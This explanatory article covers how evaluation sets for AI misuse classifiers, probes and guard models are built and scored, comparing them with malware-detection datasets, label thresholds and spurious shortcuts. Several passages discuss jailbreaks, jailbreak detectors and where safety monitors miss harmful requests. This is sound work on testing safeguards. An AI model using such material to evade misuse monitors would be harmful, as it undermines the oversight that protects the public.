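# Building evaluation sets for AI misuse classifiers: what malware detection datasets teach

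## Malware detectors, AI misuse classifiers and how each is tested

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data or locking a computer until its owner pays. Antivirus companies and academic researchers train programs called learned malware detectors to recognise it from examples. Companies that offer AI systems now train similar programs to recognise when someone uses those systems for harm, such as preparing a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These programs are usually called misuse classifiers, guard models or supervisors.

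Developers test a malware detector or misuse classifier on an evaluation set, a collection of examples labeled harmful or harmless that they kept out of training. The results depend heavily on how they build that set. Malware researchers have learned this repeatedly, often by discovering that a detector with near-perfect scores had learned to detect something other than malware. Developers of misuse classifiers face many of the same problems and have worked on them for less time.

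### From a file to a verdict

Take an app for an Android phone. A detector does not work on the app as a user sees it. Software first breaks the file down into features, which are simple facts that a program can list: the permissions that the app requests, the web addresses in its code, the order of its instructions. Each feature becomes a number, often 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The simplest detectors then compute a weighted sum,

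*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *x* is a feature, each *w* is a weight and *b* is a constant. Training consists of finding weights that give high scores to the malicious examples and low scores to the harmless ones. If the score *s* of a new app lies above a chosen threshold, the verdict is "malware"; otherwise the app passes. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained linear detectors of this sort on two published sets of features, and counted an app as malicious only if at least ten antivirus scanners had flagged it. Other detectors replace the sum with a neural network, but the order of steps stays the same.

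This procedure sets the weights according to whatever separates the two sets of examples, without using a definition of malware. As a result, in an experiment by Arp and colleagues, the web address of Google's app store became one of the strongest signs of a harmless app.

A misuse classifier takes text through the same steps. Many are language models that developers have either trained further on labelled examples or given instructions for judging the text. Another kind, the activation probe, needs less computation. While an AI model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations as its features. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes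 several designs. The simplest computes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the sums over the text, which is almost the same arithmetic as the Android detector's.

### Prompts, responses and whole exchanges

Misuse classifiers differ in what they read. A prompt classifier reads only the user's prompt. It can stop a request before the AI system responds, but it cannot take account of the answer, which may be a refusal or harmless general information. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested are all of this kind. A response classifier reads only the system's output, which is the part that could help somebody do harm, but an answer such as "yes, but use twice as much" means little without the question.

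An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the conversation as the response grows, a batch of tokens at a time. Each exchange has a single label, which is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 if it does not. But the classifier has to give a score partway through an answer, when the harmful part may not have appeared yet.

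A list of prompts can't fully test an exchange classifier, which is meant to read responses as well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 supervisors from 17 developers, using 1,400 prompts to test input filters and 1,300 prompt–response pairs to test output filters. A separate set of 6,406 prompts tested whether the systems could spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI system give help that it was trained to refuse. Existing datasets held few genuinely harmful responses, so *BELLS-O* used an AI model with few restrictions to write all of its responses. Because of this shortage, much of the public evidence on misuse classifiers concerns prompts.

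### Where AI companies use them in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run misuse classifiers in their products. Research by Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that Google uses to look for cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a cascade. A fast topical classifier checks every conversation for content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. It sends flagged conversations to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place the response in a taxonomy of threats and block it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs.

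Anthropic uses a cascade too. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of classifiers. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, had a much broader scope, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Flagged requests went to a weaker model instead of being refused, and Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. The two percentages don't show a decline in quality, because the second is a share of all sessions, harmful or not, under a much broader policy.

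Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, still has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Outsiders can seldom test these classifiers separately from the rest of the system. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's classifiers out of their comparison because the company does not offer them as a separate product. Outsiders can sometimes test the whole system. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, but those figures, which OpenAI published, combine the effects of the classifiers and the model's own refusals. Most of the evidence on the classifiers alone comes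 from evaluation sets that the developers built and keep private. OpenAI's set combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

### How to score a classifier

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the classifier's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions and fix the threshold. They should leave the evaluation set, which many papers call the test set, untouched until everything else is settled. Kramár and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in more than one set, and also drew the test examples from different kinds of text. Long attacks, long stretches of ordinary traffic, known jailbreaks and machine-generated attacks appeared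 only in the test set. A classifier that had only adapted to the style of the training prompts would do badly on these examples.

Suppose now that somebody runs a finished classifier on an evaluation set of 1,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

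Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate, or false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%, only slightly higher than the 90% that a classifier would reach by never flagging anything.

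Each of these numbers applies at only one threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more harmful exchanges but also flag more harmless ones. Developers choose this trade-off in different ways. To limit refusals for ordinary users, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it withstood attack. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted mix of misses and false alarms on their validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. For Fable 5, Anthropic put more weight on catching harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign. A recall figure without the false positive rate at the same threshold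 is therefore nearly useless for comparing two classifiers. It is even less useful if the developers picked the threshold by looking at the evaluation set, because the result then partly reflects that choice.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but it is easy to read too much into it. Arp and colleagues constructed a case with a hundred harmless examples for every harmful one, in which a detector catches 99% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The curve looks excellent, but in use the detector would raise 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. This happens because the base rate, the share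 of harmful cases in the traffic that the classifier receives, is low. Precision and F1 change with the base rate, while recall and the false positive rate do not, as long as the kinds of examples stay the same.

A total also doesn't show which kinds of harmful examples the classifier misses. Malware researchers sort samples into families, groups that share code or origin. The 80 catches in the table might all belong to one large family, and the 20 misses to a small family that the classifier never detects. In AI misuse, the nearest counterpart to a family is a kind of harm or an attack technique. Waibl and colleagues distinguish 11 kinds of harm and 13 jailbreak techniques.

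### What the two fields share

Builders of AI misuse classifiers can learn from malware research because harmful examples in both fields are rare, hard to obtain and risky to share. Arp and colleagues point out that people install malware much less often than the proportions in most experiments imply, and OpenAI had to write examples of some dangerous behaviour because its traffic contained none. Researchers on Android malware depend on a handful of public sources, and conversations with an AI system are private. A malware sample can be used in an attack. Waibl and colleagues release their datasets only to people who request access, and the harmful responses are the most sensitive part.

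Unlike classifiers that recognise cats in photographs, malware detectors and AI misuse classifiers face people who try to evade them. Malware authors rewrite their programs once detectors catch them, and people who want forbidden help from an AI system reword their prompts. Testing a classifier on last year's attacks may therefore reveal little about how well it detects this year's.

Under these conditions, researchers in both fields collect harmful examples from one source and harmless ones from another, fill gaps with synthetic data, and use labels from automated tools. These workarounds are reasonable, but most of the known faults in the datasets start with them.

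### Where the comparison strains

An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does, and malware that has been altered so much that it crashes is no longer a threat. Text can't be tested this way, so experts have to judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. Waibl and colleagues did not try to verify whether the harmful responses in their set were factually correct, because they considered this outside their expertise and also irrelevant, since a supervisor is meant to assess intent and type of content.

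The correct label for a text also depends on policy, which changes. Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In June 2026, the company widened this to almost all of biology because the new model was more capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that staff then narrowed the classifier's rules to exclude benign uses, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The same student's question about cell biology could therefore change labels twice in a few months, and an evaluation set labelled under the June rules would count the August classifier's improvements as errors.

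Context and intent make prompts even harder to label. Growing a dangerous pathogen is a step towards making either a weapon or a live vaccine. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests about hacking look very much like the everyday work of people who defend computer systems. OpenAI allows security researchers it has vetted to do some of this work and blocks it for everyone else, so the right label for a prompt can depend on who sent it, which a dataset containing only the text cannot represent.

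The patterns that activation classifiers detect differ from one AI model to the next, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model. A stored collection of texts is not enough to test one, because the tester also has to run the texts through the model that the classifier was trained for.

Malware labels can also be unreliable, though much less so than AI misuse labels. Researchers often take them from VirusTotal, a service that submits a file to many antivirus engines at once, but Arp and colleagues warn that its results are not always consistent. Some software is also unwanted without being clearly malicious.

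### How common the faults are

Two groups of researchers have counted methodological faults in published security research. Their figures indicate how easily careful people make such mistakes, but cannot be used as error rates for the AI field because neither group set out to survey the datasets behind misuse classifiers.

Arp and colleagues drew up a list of ten faults and looked for them in 30 papers published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences. Six of the papers concern malware detection, and the rest cover topics from network intrusion to online scams. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present, and gave the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The reviewers agreed well before these discussions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for reliable ratings).

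Sampling bias (data that do not represent the real problem well enough) was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping (training with information that would not be available in practice, such as test examples or future data) in 73%. More than half of the papers evaluated their systems only in the laboratory, used unsuitable performance measures or had an inadequate account of the attacker. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and only 22% of the instances were acknowledged in the text.

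The reviewers picked the papers behind these numbers as representative examples, not at random, and "partly present" includes cases in which a paper had dealt with some of the problem. Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 authors whose papers were reviewed. The 49 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average, and all of them accepted that their paper might have at least one fault.

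Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Chasing Shadows* for research on language models and security, using a new list of nine faults. They searched four security and four software engineering conferences for 2023 and 2024, screened over a thousand candidates and kept all 72 papers that met their criteria, a more systematic selection than the earlier review's. Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, two to each, at first without seeing each other's assessments, and a larger group settled the disagreements that remained. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. The earlier review's figure was 22%, but the difference doesn't show that awareness has fallen, because the lists of faults differ and the newer review also counts faults that are only likely.

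Evertz and colleagues found leakage, the presence of test examples in the training data, in 47 of the 72 papers they examined, or 65% (elsewhere they put the figure at 57%). In 27 of the 47, they inferred it because the test data had been on the internet before the language model's training ended, so the model had probably seen them. Misuse classifiers may have the same problem, since developers build many of them from language models trained on much of the web. Evertz and colleagues also showed, in an experiment on finding software vulnerabilities, that leaked test data raise scores.

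The most common fault in the papers they reviewed was not saying exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. It was fully present in 53 papers, none of which discussed it. The omission matters because results can differ widely between versions. When Evertz and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 the task of picking out hateful posts, which is close to what a misuse classifier does, one had a recall of 82% and the other 41%.

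## Deciding what counts as harmful and assigning labels

The GPT-4 versions scored so differently because they applied different criteria for hate. Evertz and colleagues give the example of a tweet insulting an unvaccinated person, which their dataset labels as hateful. The version with the highest recall also labelled it hateful, treating the insult as an attack on a group. GPT-4.1, a later model, identified the insult but classified the tweet as merely toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. Both answers are defensible, and which one counts as an error depends on the definition chosen before the test.

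Builders of an evaluation set for misuse classifiers make several choices, whether or not they write them down: what receives a single label, which policy defines harm, and whether the label describes the user's intent, the content of the text or the success of an attack.

### What a label applies to

A label can apply to a prompt, a response or a whole conversation. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for guard models, human annotators labelled whole dialogues. If a user asks for help with a crime and the system refuses, "unsafe" may be the right label for the dialogue, but it is wrong for the response. A response classifier that correctly labelled the refusal safe would be marked wrong. *Aegis2.0* therefore added labels for individual responses, decided by majority vote of three language models, and found them especially useful for refusals. WildGuardTrain, the dataset used to train the guard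 model in *GLiGuard* (2026), avoids this problem by labelling separately whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe and whether the system complied.

In their jailbreak tests, Waibl and colleagues label each prompt by the intent of the request. A harmless request wrapped in a jailbreak counts as benign, and a harmful one counts as harmful whether or not the jailbreak would work on a particular model. By these labels, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. A company that wanted to block every jailbreak template, regardless of the request, would count many of those flags as correct.

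Other researchers label content. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructed its language-model judges to treat an answer as safe if it was a refusal or made no sense, no matter how harmful the question was.

A third option is to label a prompt by whether the jailbreak works. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built one detector that looks only for successful jailbreaks. It combines the suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. Their other detector reads only the prompt, and they accepted either label for failed attempts. Success is easier to check than intent because anyone can run the attack, but it depends on the model as well as the prompt. A jailbreak that works on Mistral-7B, the small model they used, may fail on a newer one, and its label would then change even though the text is the same.

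The policy matters most when builders pool existing data. *DT-Guard* (2026) points out that publicly available safety datasets differ in their categories and criteria, and its developers relabelled the data before training on it. Anyone who merges such datasets without relabelling them tests a classifier against several policies at once.

### Counting antivirus votes

Researchers who take malware labels from VirusTotal must combine many engines' verdicts into one label, usually by counting how many engines flag the file. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used the service. Of the 93 that explained how they derived labels, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those called a file malicious if at least one engine did. A few required 40 engines, or half of all the engines. Ten papers relied on a hand-picked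 group of reputable engines, but the groups differed from paper to paper and the researchers gave no clear criterion for choosing them.

The threshold also determines which files enter the dataset. Researchers usually take harmless examples from the files that no engine flags and malware from the files at or above the threshold. They leave out everything in between, which they call grayware, a word that also covers unwanted software such as adware. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a threshold of 4 excludes over 56% of the apps that are not clearly benign in AndroZoo, a research collection of more than 25 million Android apps.

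Chow and colleagues then tested whether the missing apps affect a detector's score. Two widely used Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, have thresholds of 15 and 4, respectively. The researchers drew new malware for each dataset at other thresholds, imitating the original sources and monthly numbers, and repeated every draw three times. The table gives the results for HCC, generally the best of the five detectors they tried. The measure is AUT (area under time), which here is the F1 score averaged over successive periods after training.

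| Dataset and test period | Threshold 15 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, whole period | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| APIGraph, last 18 months | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Transcendent, yearly average | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Lowering the threshold to 4 made no significant difference on APIGraph over the whole period, but lowering it to 2 did, and the gap was widest at the end, when the detector's training was most out of date. The differences on Transcendent were not significant. The 0.84 comes from the original APIGraph dataset, not from a new draw at 15, so redrawing may have contributed to the fall, though the result at 4 over the whole period suggests it did not contribute much.

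Chow and colleagues conclude that researchers must label a file as malware when at least two engines flag it, because this threshold keeps more of the malware that exists. Only seven of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed used it. They do not recommend a threshold of 1 because labels based on a single vote are too noisy. But a file with two votes can also be harmless, so F1 scores on APIGraph may be lower because malware that few engines flag is harder to detect, or because more of the "malware" is mislabelled goodware. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

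Tests on files whose true nature is known favour low thresholds, though not 2 in particular. *Maat* (2020) found that thresholds of 3 or 4 were more accurate than a threshold of 1 or of half the engines for recent Android apps that researchers had labelled by hand. Zhu and colleagues built a small set of verified Windows files and found that thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well for ordinary programs. A good threshold was very difficult to find once the harmless programs were obfuscated, meaning that their code was scrambled, as legitimate companies also do to protect it from copying.

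A threshold of 2 is also weak because some engines vote almost identically. Zhu and colleagues found that BitDefender, GData and three others formed a cluster on both Windows and Android files, so two votes may not be independent. Builders can reduce the problem by counting such a cluster as a single vote. They can also store the number of votes with each file and report recall separately for files with two or three votes and files with twenty. Readers who distrust the weakly supported labels can then see how much those labels affect recall.

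Under Arp and colleagues' stricter rule for test data, examples with uncertain labels must stay in. A detector in use will have to classify such files, so a test without them misrepresents the task. Removing them also relies on information that nobody has when a new file arrives.

Careful researchers break this rule for understandable reasons. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) wanted reliably harmless programs for *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They installed software from a moderated collection on a clean computer and dropped any program that more than three engines flagged, which removed hacking and scanning tools that closely resemble malware. In their main malware set, at least 20 engines had flagged over 93% of the samples. Tests on these two groups seldom include files that the engines disagree about. Even the threshold of 2 leaves out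 files that only one engine flags, and Chow and colleagues call the treatment of grayware an open problem.

### When the votes change

VirusTotal's result for a file also depends on the day of the scan. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that were new to the service, resubmitted them daily for over a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than half of these changes were glitches in which an engine switched its verdict and then switched it back the next day. Updates to the engines accounted for 67% of all changes.

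The threshold determined how many of these changes affected the final label. With a threshold of 1, 41.6% of the files were labelled malicious on some days and harmless on others. With a threshold of 2 the share was 3.1%, but at 40 it was 30.2%. Because Zhu and colleagues chose files so that about half had at least one vote on the first day, these percentages apply to suspicious files and would be lower for software in general. The drop between 1 and 2 is still the best argument for Chow and colleagues' advice, since 2 is the lowest threshold that gives stable labels. Zhu and colleagues warn, however, that stable labels can be wrong.

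Newer labels are not always better either. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) tracked hand-labelled apps between July and November 2019. During that period, VirusTotal removed some engines from its reports on two malicious apps, even though those engines had correctly detected them. This made it harder for the two apps to reach a threshold for being labelled malicious.

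Family names change as well. Dambra and colleagues rechecked 239,417 malware samples 54 days after they finished collecting them, and their labelling tool assigned 9.7% to a different family. Recall by family could therefore change after two months with the same detector and the same files, even if every sample is still labelled malware.

Arp and colleagues advise researchers to delay labelling until the labels are stable. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting did little to settle individual engines' verdicts, many of which were still changing after a year. They recommend submitting each file on three consecutive days to remove glitches, then using a sensible threshold for the number of engines that must flag it. Of the 115 papers they surveyed, 104 relied on the results of a single day.

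### People and language models as labellers

AI misuse has no equivalent of VirusTotal. Labels come from people, language models or both, and it can be hard to find out which. For example, *GLiGuard* describes the labels in WildGuardTrain as human annotations. WildGuardTrain is part of a larger dataset, WildGuardMix. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix and attributes mistakes in the original labels to automated labellers.

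In that recheck, human annotators agreed with the original label for 72.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of the prompts that disguised their purpose from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the plainly worded ones. Some of the disagreement may be weak, because annotators could say they were uncertain and the comparison combines their uncertain and confident answers. Even so, a classifier that matched the new annotators perfectly would score 72.5% accuracy against the old labels. A lead of one or two points on such a dataset is therefore poor evidence that one classifier is better than another.

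Developers of guard models have begun to blame labels for their systems' errors, sometimes with good reason. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports on 1,420 cases in which the model disagreed with public benchmarks. Its developers judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of these cases, and in 77% of those where the model had supposedly missed a harmful prompt. The prompts they thought were wrongly labeled harmful included paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggerations. The developers had an interest in this result, and they reviewed only the disagreements. Correcting labels this way can only raise the model's score, because any wrong label the model agreed with stays in the data and counts as a success.

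*Protect* (2025) attributes bad labels to keyword-based labeling. Its developers checked public datasets by hand and found that many labels had been assigned this way, without regard to context. They had a stronger model propose corrections to the text labels, from harmful to harmless and the reverse, and then checked samples of the changes themselves.

Language models now do much of the labeling by reading each example and judging it. Evertz and colleagues found that 15 of the 72 papers they reviewed had used, or probably used, such labels without fully validating them. Nine of the 15 acknowledged the problem, a higher share than for any other fault in the review.

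Researchers who do validate their judges often find good agreement. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, three models voted on each response, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language. The two agreed about 94% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on only 80 examples and reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

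κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between judges and people was 0.741 for final responses and 0.708 for the reasoning that came before them, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. To put the two results on one scale, assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which makes *p*ₑ 0.5. The 94% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.88, and a kappa of 0.741 to raw agreement of about 87%.

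Agreement depends heavily on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also gave contrasting verdicts on the same text. Misuse in biology or cybersecurity probably resembles unsafe financial advice more than violence, since the harm can lie in a technical detail that a layperson would miss. So a judge's agreement with ordinary readers on violent text doesn't show that it can recognise a workable method for growing a pathogen.

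A majority vote among judges helps only if they make different mistakes, as the clusters of antivirus engines show. *Aegis2.0* uses the combination of judges and instructions whose verdicts correlated best with existing labels from the WildGuard project, so its jury is likely to repeat any errors in those labels. Judges also change when their makers update them, as antivirus engines do. Labeling the hateful posts with the two GPT-4 versions would have produced two quite different evaluation sets. A builder who uses a judge should therefore record its exact version, its instructions and the date.

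### Reusing somebody else's labels

A label that was right for its original purpose can be wrong for a new test. Piet and colleagues wanted dated examples of universal jailbreaks, which are reusable texts that can carry any harmful request, so they used JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks. Using keyword searches, the researchers identified 1,036 of these as role-play stories that were written to obtain explicit content and cannot carry other requests. They also searched for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks, which produced 318 candidates, and confirmed 223 of them by hand.

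They read the remaining 1,320 and sorted them into six categories:

- universal jailbreaks without a harmful request
- universal jailbreaks with one
- jailbreaks for a single use
- harmful requests without a jailbreak
- benign or borderline prompts
- instructions to the user about how to use a prompt

Piet and colleagues could use only the first two categories, which held 643 and 72 prompts. In all, they kept about 35% of the prompts marked as jailbreaks. Many of the others were correctly labelled but were not the kind of jailbreak they wanted, and JailbreakHub had not been designed for testing detectors.

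The harmless examples needed checking too, because Piet and colleagues took them from WildChat, whose conversations nobody had screened for jailbreaks. They had Mistral answer each prompt, used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag toxic answers, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced them. Removing the 54 jailbreaks they found left 19,650 benign prompts.

If the 54 jailbreaks had kept their benign labels, a perfect detector would have flagged all of them and appeared to have a false positive rate of about 0.27%, well above the 0.1% at which Piet and colleagues wanted to measure recall. Other jailbreaks may remain in the benign data, since the check could not find any that Mistral refused or that the moderation tool missed. A developer who wants to demonstrate a lower false positive rate needs benign data with fewer mislabeled examples.

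### Borderline cases and dual-use requests

Waibl and colleagues included only clearly harmful and clearly benign examples in their set of prompts for content moderation. Two of them approved every prompt and discussed their disagreements, but they did not use independent annotators or measure agreement. Excluding borderline content makes the labels more trustworthy and the errors easier to interpret, but it also makes the test easier, much as a high VirusTotal threshold does.

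The effect is clearest for Qwen3Guard, the guard model that led on that set. It has a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe, and Waibl and colleagues ran it in a strict mode that counts controversial prompts as harmful. It caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false positives. However, a strict mode should produce the most false positives on borderline but acceptable requests, and the set contains none. The result supports Qwen3Guard's lead on clear cases but is little help in estimating how many legitimate users the strict mode would block.

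Builders can keep the borderline cases and mark them. *DT-Guard* gives the label "borderline" to examples on which three votes split two to one, although it does this for training data. In an evaluation set, the builder can count these cases first as harmful and then as harmless. Suppose that the invented test of 1,000 exchanges described earlier also had 60 borderline ones, and that the classifier flagged 30 of them:

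| Treatment of the 60 borderline cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80% | 5% |
| Counted as harmful | 69% | 5% |
| Counted as harmless | 80% | 7.8% |

Leaving them out gives both the better recall and the better false positive rate. Reporting all three rows follows Arp and colleagues' rule without claiming that anyone knows the right label.

Borderline requests to an AI system resemble grayware in that labellers disagree about both and researchers tend to remove both from their datasets. The hacking and scanning tools that Dambra and colleagues dropped are the closest match, because a network's administrator and an intruder can use the same tool. Many requests to AI systems are dual-use in this sense, and a developer who leaves them out of the evaluation set does not test the classifier on some of the hardest cases it will have to handle.

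The comparison fails when it comes to resolving the disagreement. An analyst can often settle a disputed file by running it. With a dual-use request, two people can agree about everything in the text and still choose different labels, because they follow different policies or imagine different users. Asking more annotators would measure the disagreement more precisely without settling it. (Antivirus companies have a milder version of this problem with adware, where the verdict depends on how much nuisance a company thinks its customers should put up with.)

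Time also affects the labels differently. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, even though the mix of prompts does. This assumption is reasonable for universal jailbreaks and most malware, but it fails for requests such as the student's question about cell biology, because Anthropic's policy changed. When an antivirus engine changes its verdict, a researcher can at least ask which verdict was right, but after a policy change the builder has to work out which rules the classifier is supposed to enforce and relabel the set to match.

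Relabeling examples after a policy change is much less work if the annotators recorded more than a verdict. *DT-Guard* stores the user's intent and the category of risk separately from the safety label. A builder could also record the level of technical detail and the version of the policy. If the rules on biology changed, the builder would then need to recheck only the biology examples. The builder could also keep the old verdicts beside the new ones, to score last year's classifier and this year's under the same policy.

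## Choosing sources that do not reveal the label

A test can be unfair even when every label is correct, if the harmful and harmless examples come from different places. Suppose a builder takes harmful prompts from a forum where people trade jailbreaks, and harmless ones from a log of ordinary chatbot conversations. The forum posts are long and carefully edited, while the logged prompts are short and full of typos. A classifier can then score well by recognising forum posts, without learning anything about harm. A feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with harm is called a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Piet and colleagues assembled their data in roughly this way, taking jailbreaks from Reddit and Discord and harmless prompts from WildChat, although their detectors did not necessarily exploit the difference between sources.

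Classifiers pick up shortcuts in training, but a shortcut raises the score only if the evaluation set contains it too. When developers randomly split one collection into training and evaluation sets, both usually contain the same shortcuts. Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed, and Evertz and colleagues judged them likely in more than 20% of the papers in their own review. The true shares may be higher, because a reviewer can rarely rule out a shortcut when the researchers never examined what their detector relied on.

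### Detectors that learned the app store

The harmless programs that come with Windows are the easiest to collect, and most researchers have used them. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), detectors trained on these files can learn to detect the string "Microsoft Windows" and classify everything from other companies as malware.

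Android researchers can run into the same problem even when they draw all their apps from one collection, such as AndroZoo, which gathers apps from many stores. Arp and colleagues found that an app picked at random from AndroZoo had about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, the official store. Among apps flagged by at least ten antivirus engines, the chance of picking one from a Chinese store was 70%. Random sampling therefore takes most of the harmless apps from Google Play and most of the malware from Chinese stores.

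To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores. They trained a linear detector on the DREBIN features, which include the web addresses in an app's code. Then they replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, kept the same harmless apps, and repeated the test. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, so the detector missed more than four times as much malware. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because malware made up just one app in eleven. For this detector, the address of Google's app store, play.google.com, was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

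Deleting that address would not have solved the problem. The second detector used OPSEQS, a set of features based on the sequence of an app's instructions, which contains no web addresses. Its recall fell even more, from 0.883 to 0.734. Apps from different stores evidently differ in many ways. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect, since it had to get past Google's checks. If so, the drop overstates the effect of the shortcut.

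Chow and colleagues used a more complete design. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from a group of other stores. They could then build one dataset with harmless apps from Google Play and malware from the other stores, a second with the sources swapped, and others in which both classes came from the same place. For each test they trained detectors on 20,000 apps, tested them on 5,000 and averaged the F1 score over three draws. The table gives the results for a detector with the DREBIN features and for HCC.

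| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each class from a different source | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Each class from a different source | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other stores | Other stores | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other stores | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other stores | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |

Swapping the sources reduced DREBIN's F1 from 0.899 to 0.082. Flagging every app would have scored far higher, so the detector was mostly sorting apps by store and getting the labels backwards. In the reverse experiment, which began with the other confounded dataset, F1 fell from 0.829 to 0.142.

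In the remaining rows, DREBIN scored 0.776 when both classes came from Google Play, which is a better estimate of its ability on that store's apps than 0.899. But a detector trained on Google Play did badly on apps from other stores, even though the store no longer revealed the label. Some of what it had learned about malware was true only of malware on Google Play. A change of source can therefore lower a score because the detector loses a shortcut or because the sources really differ, and only a dataset with both classes from each source can separate these causes.

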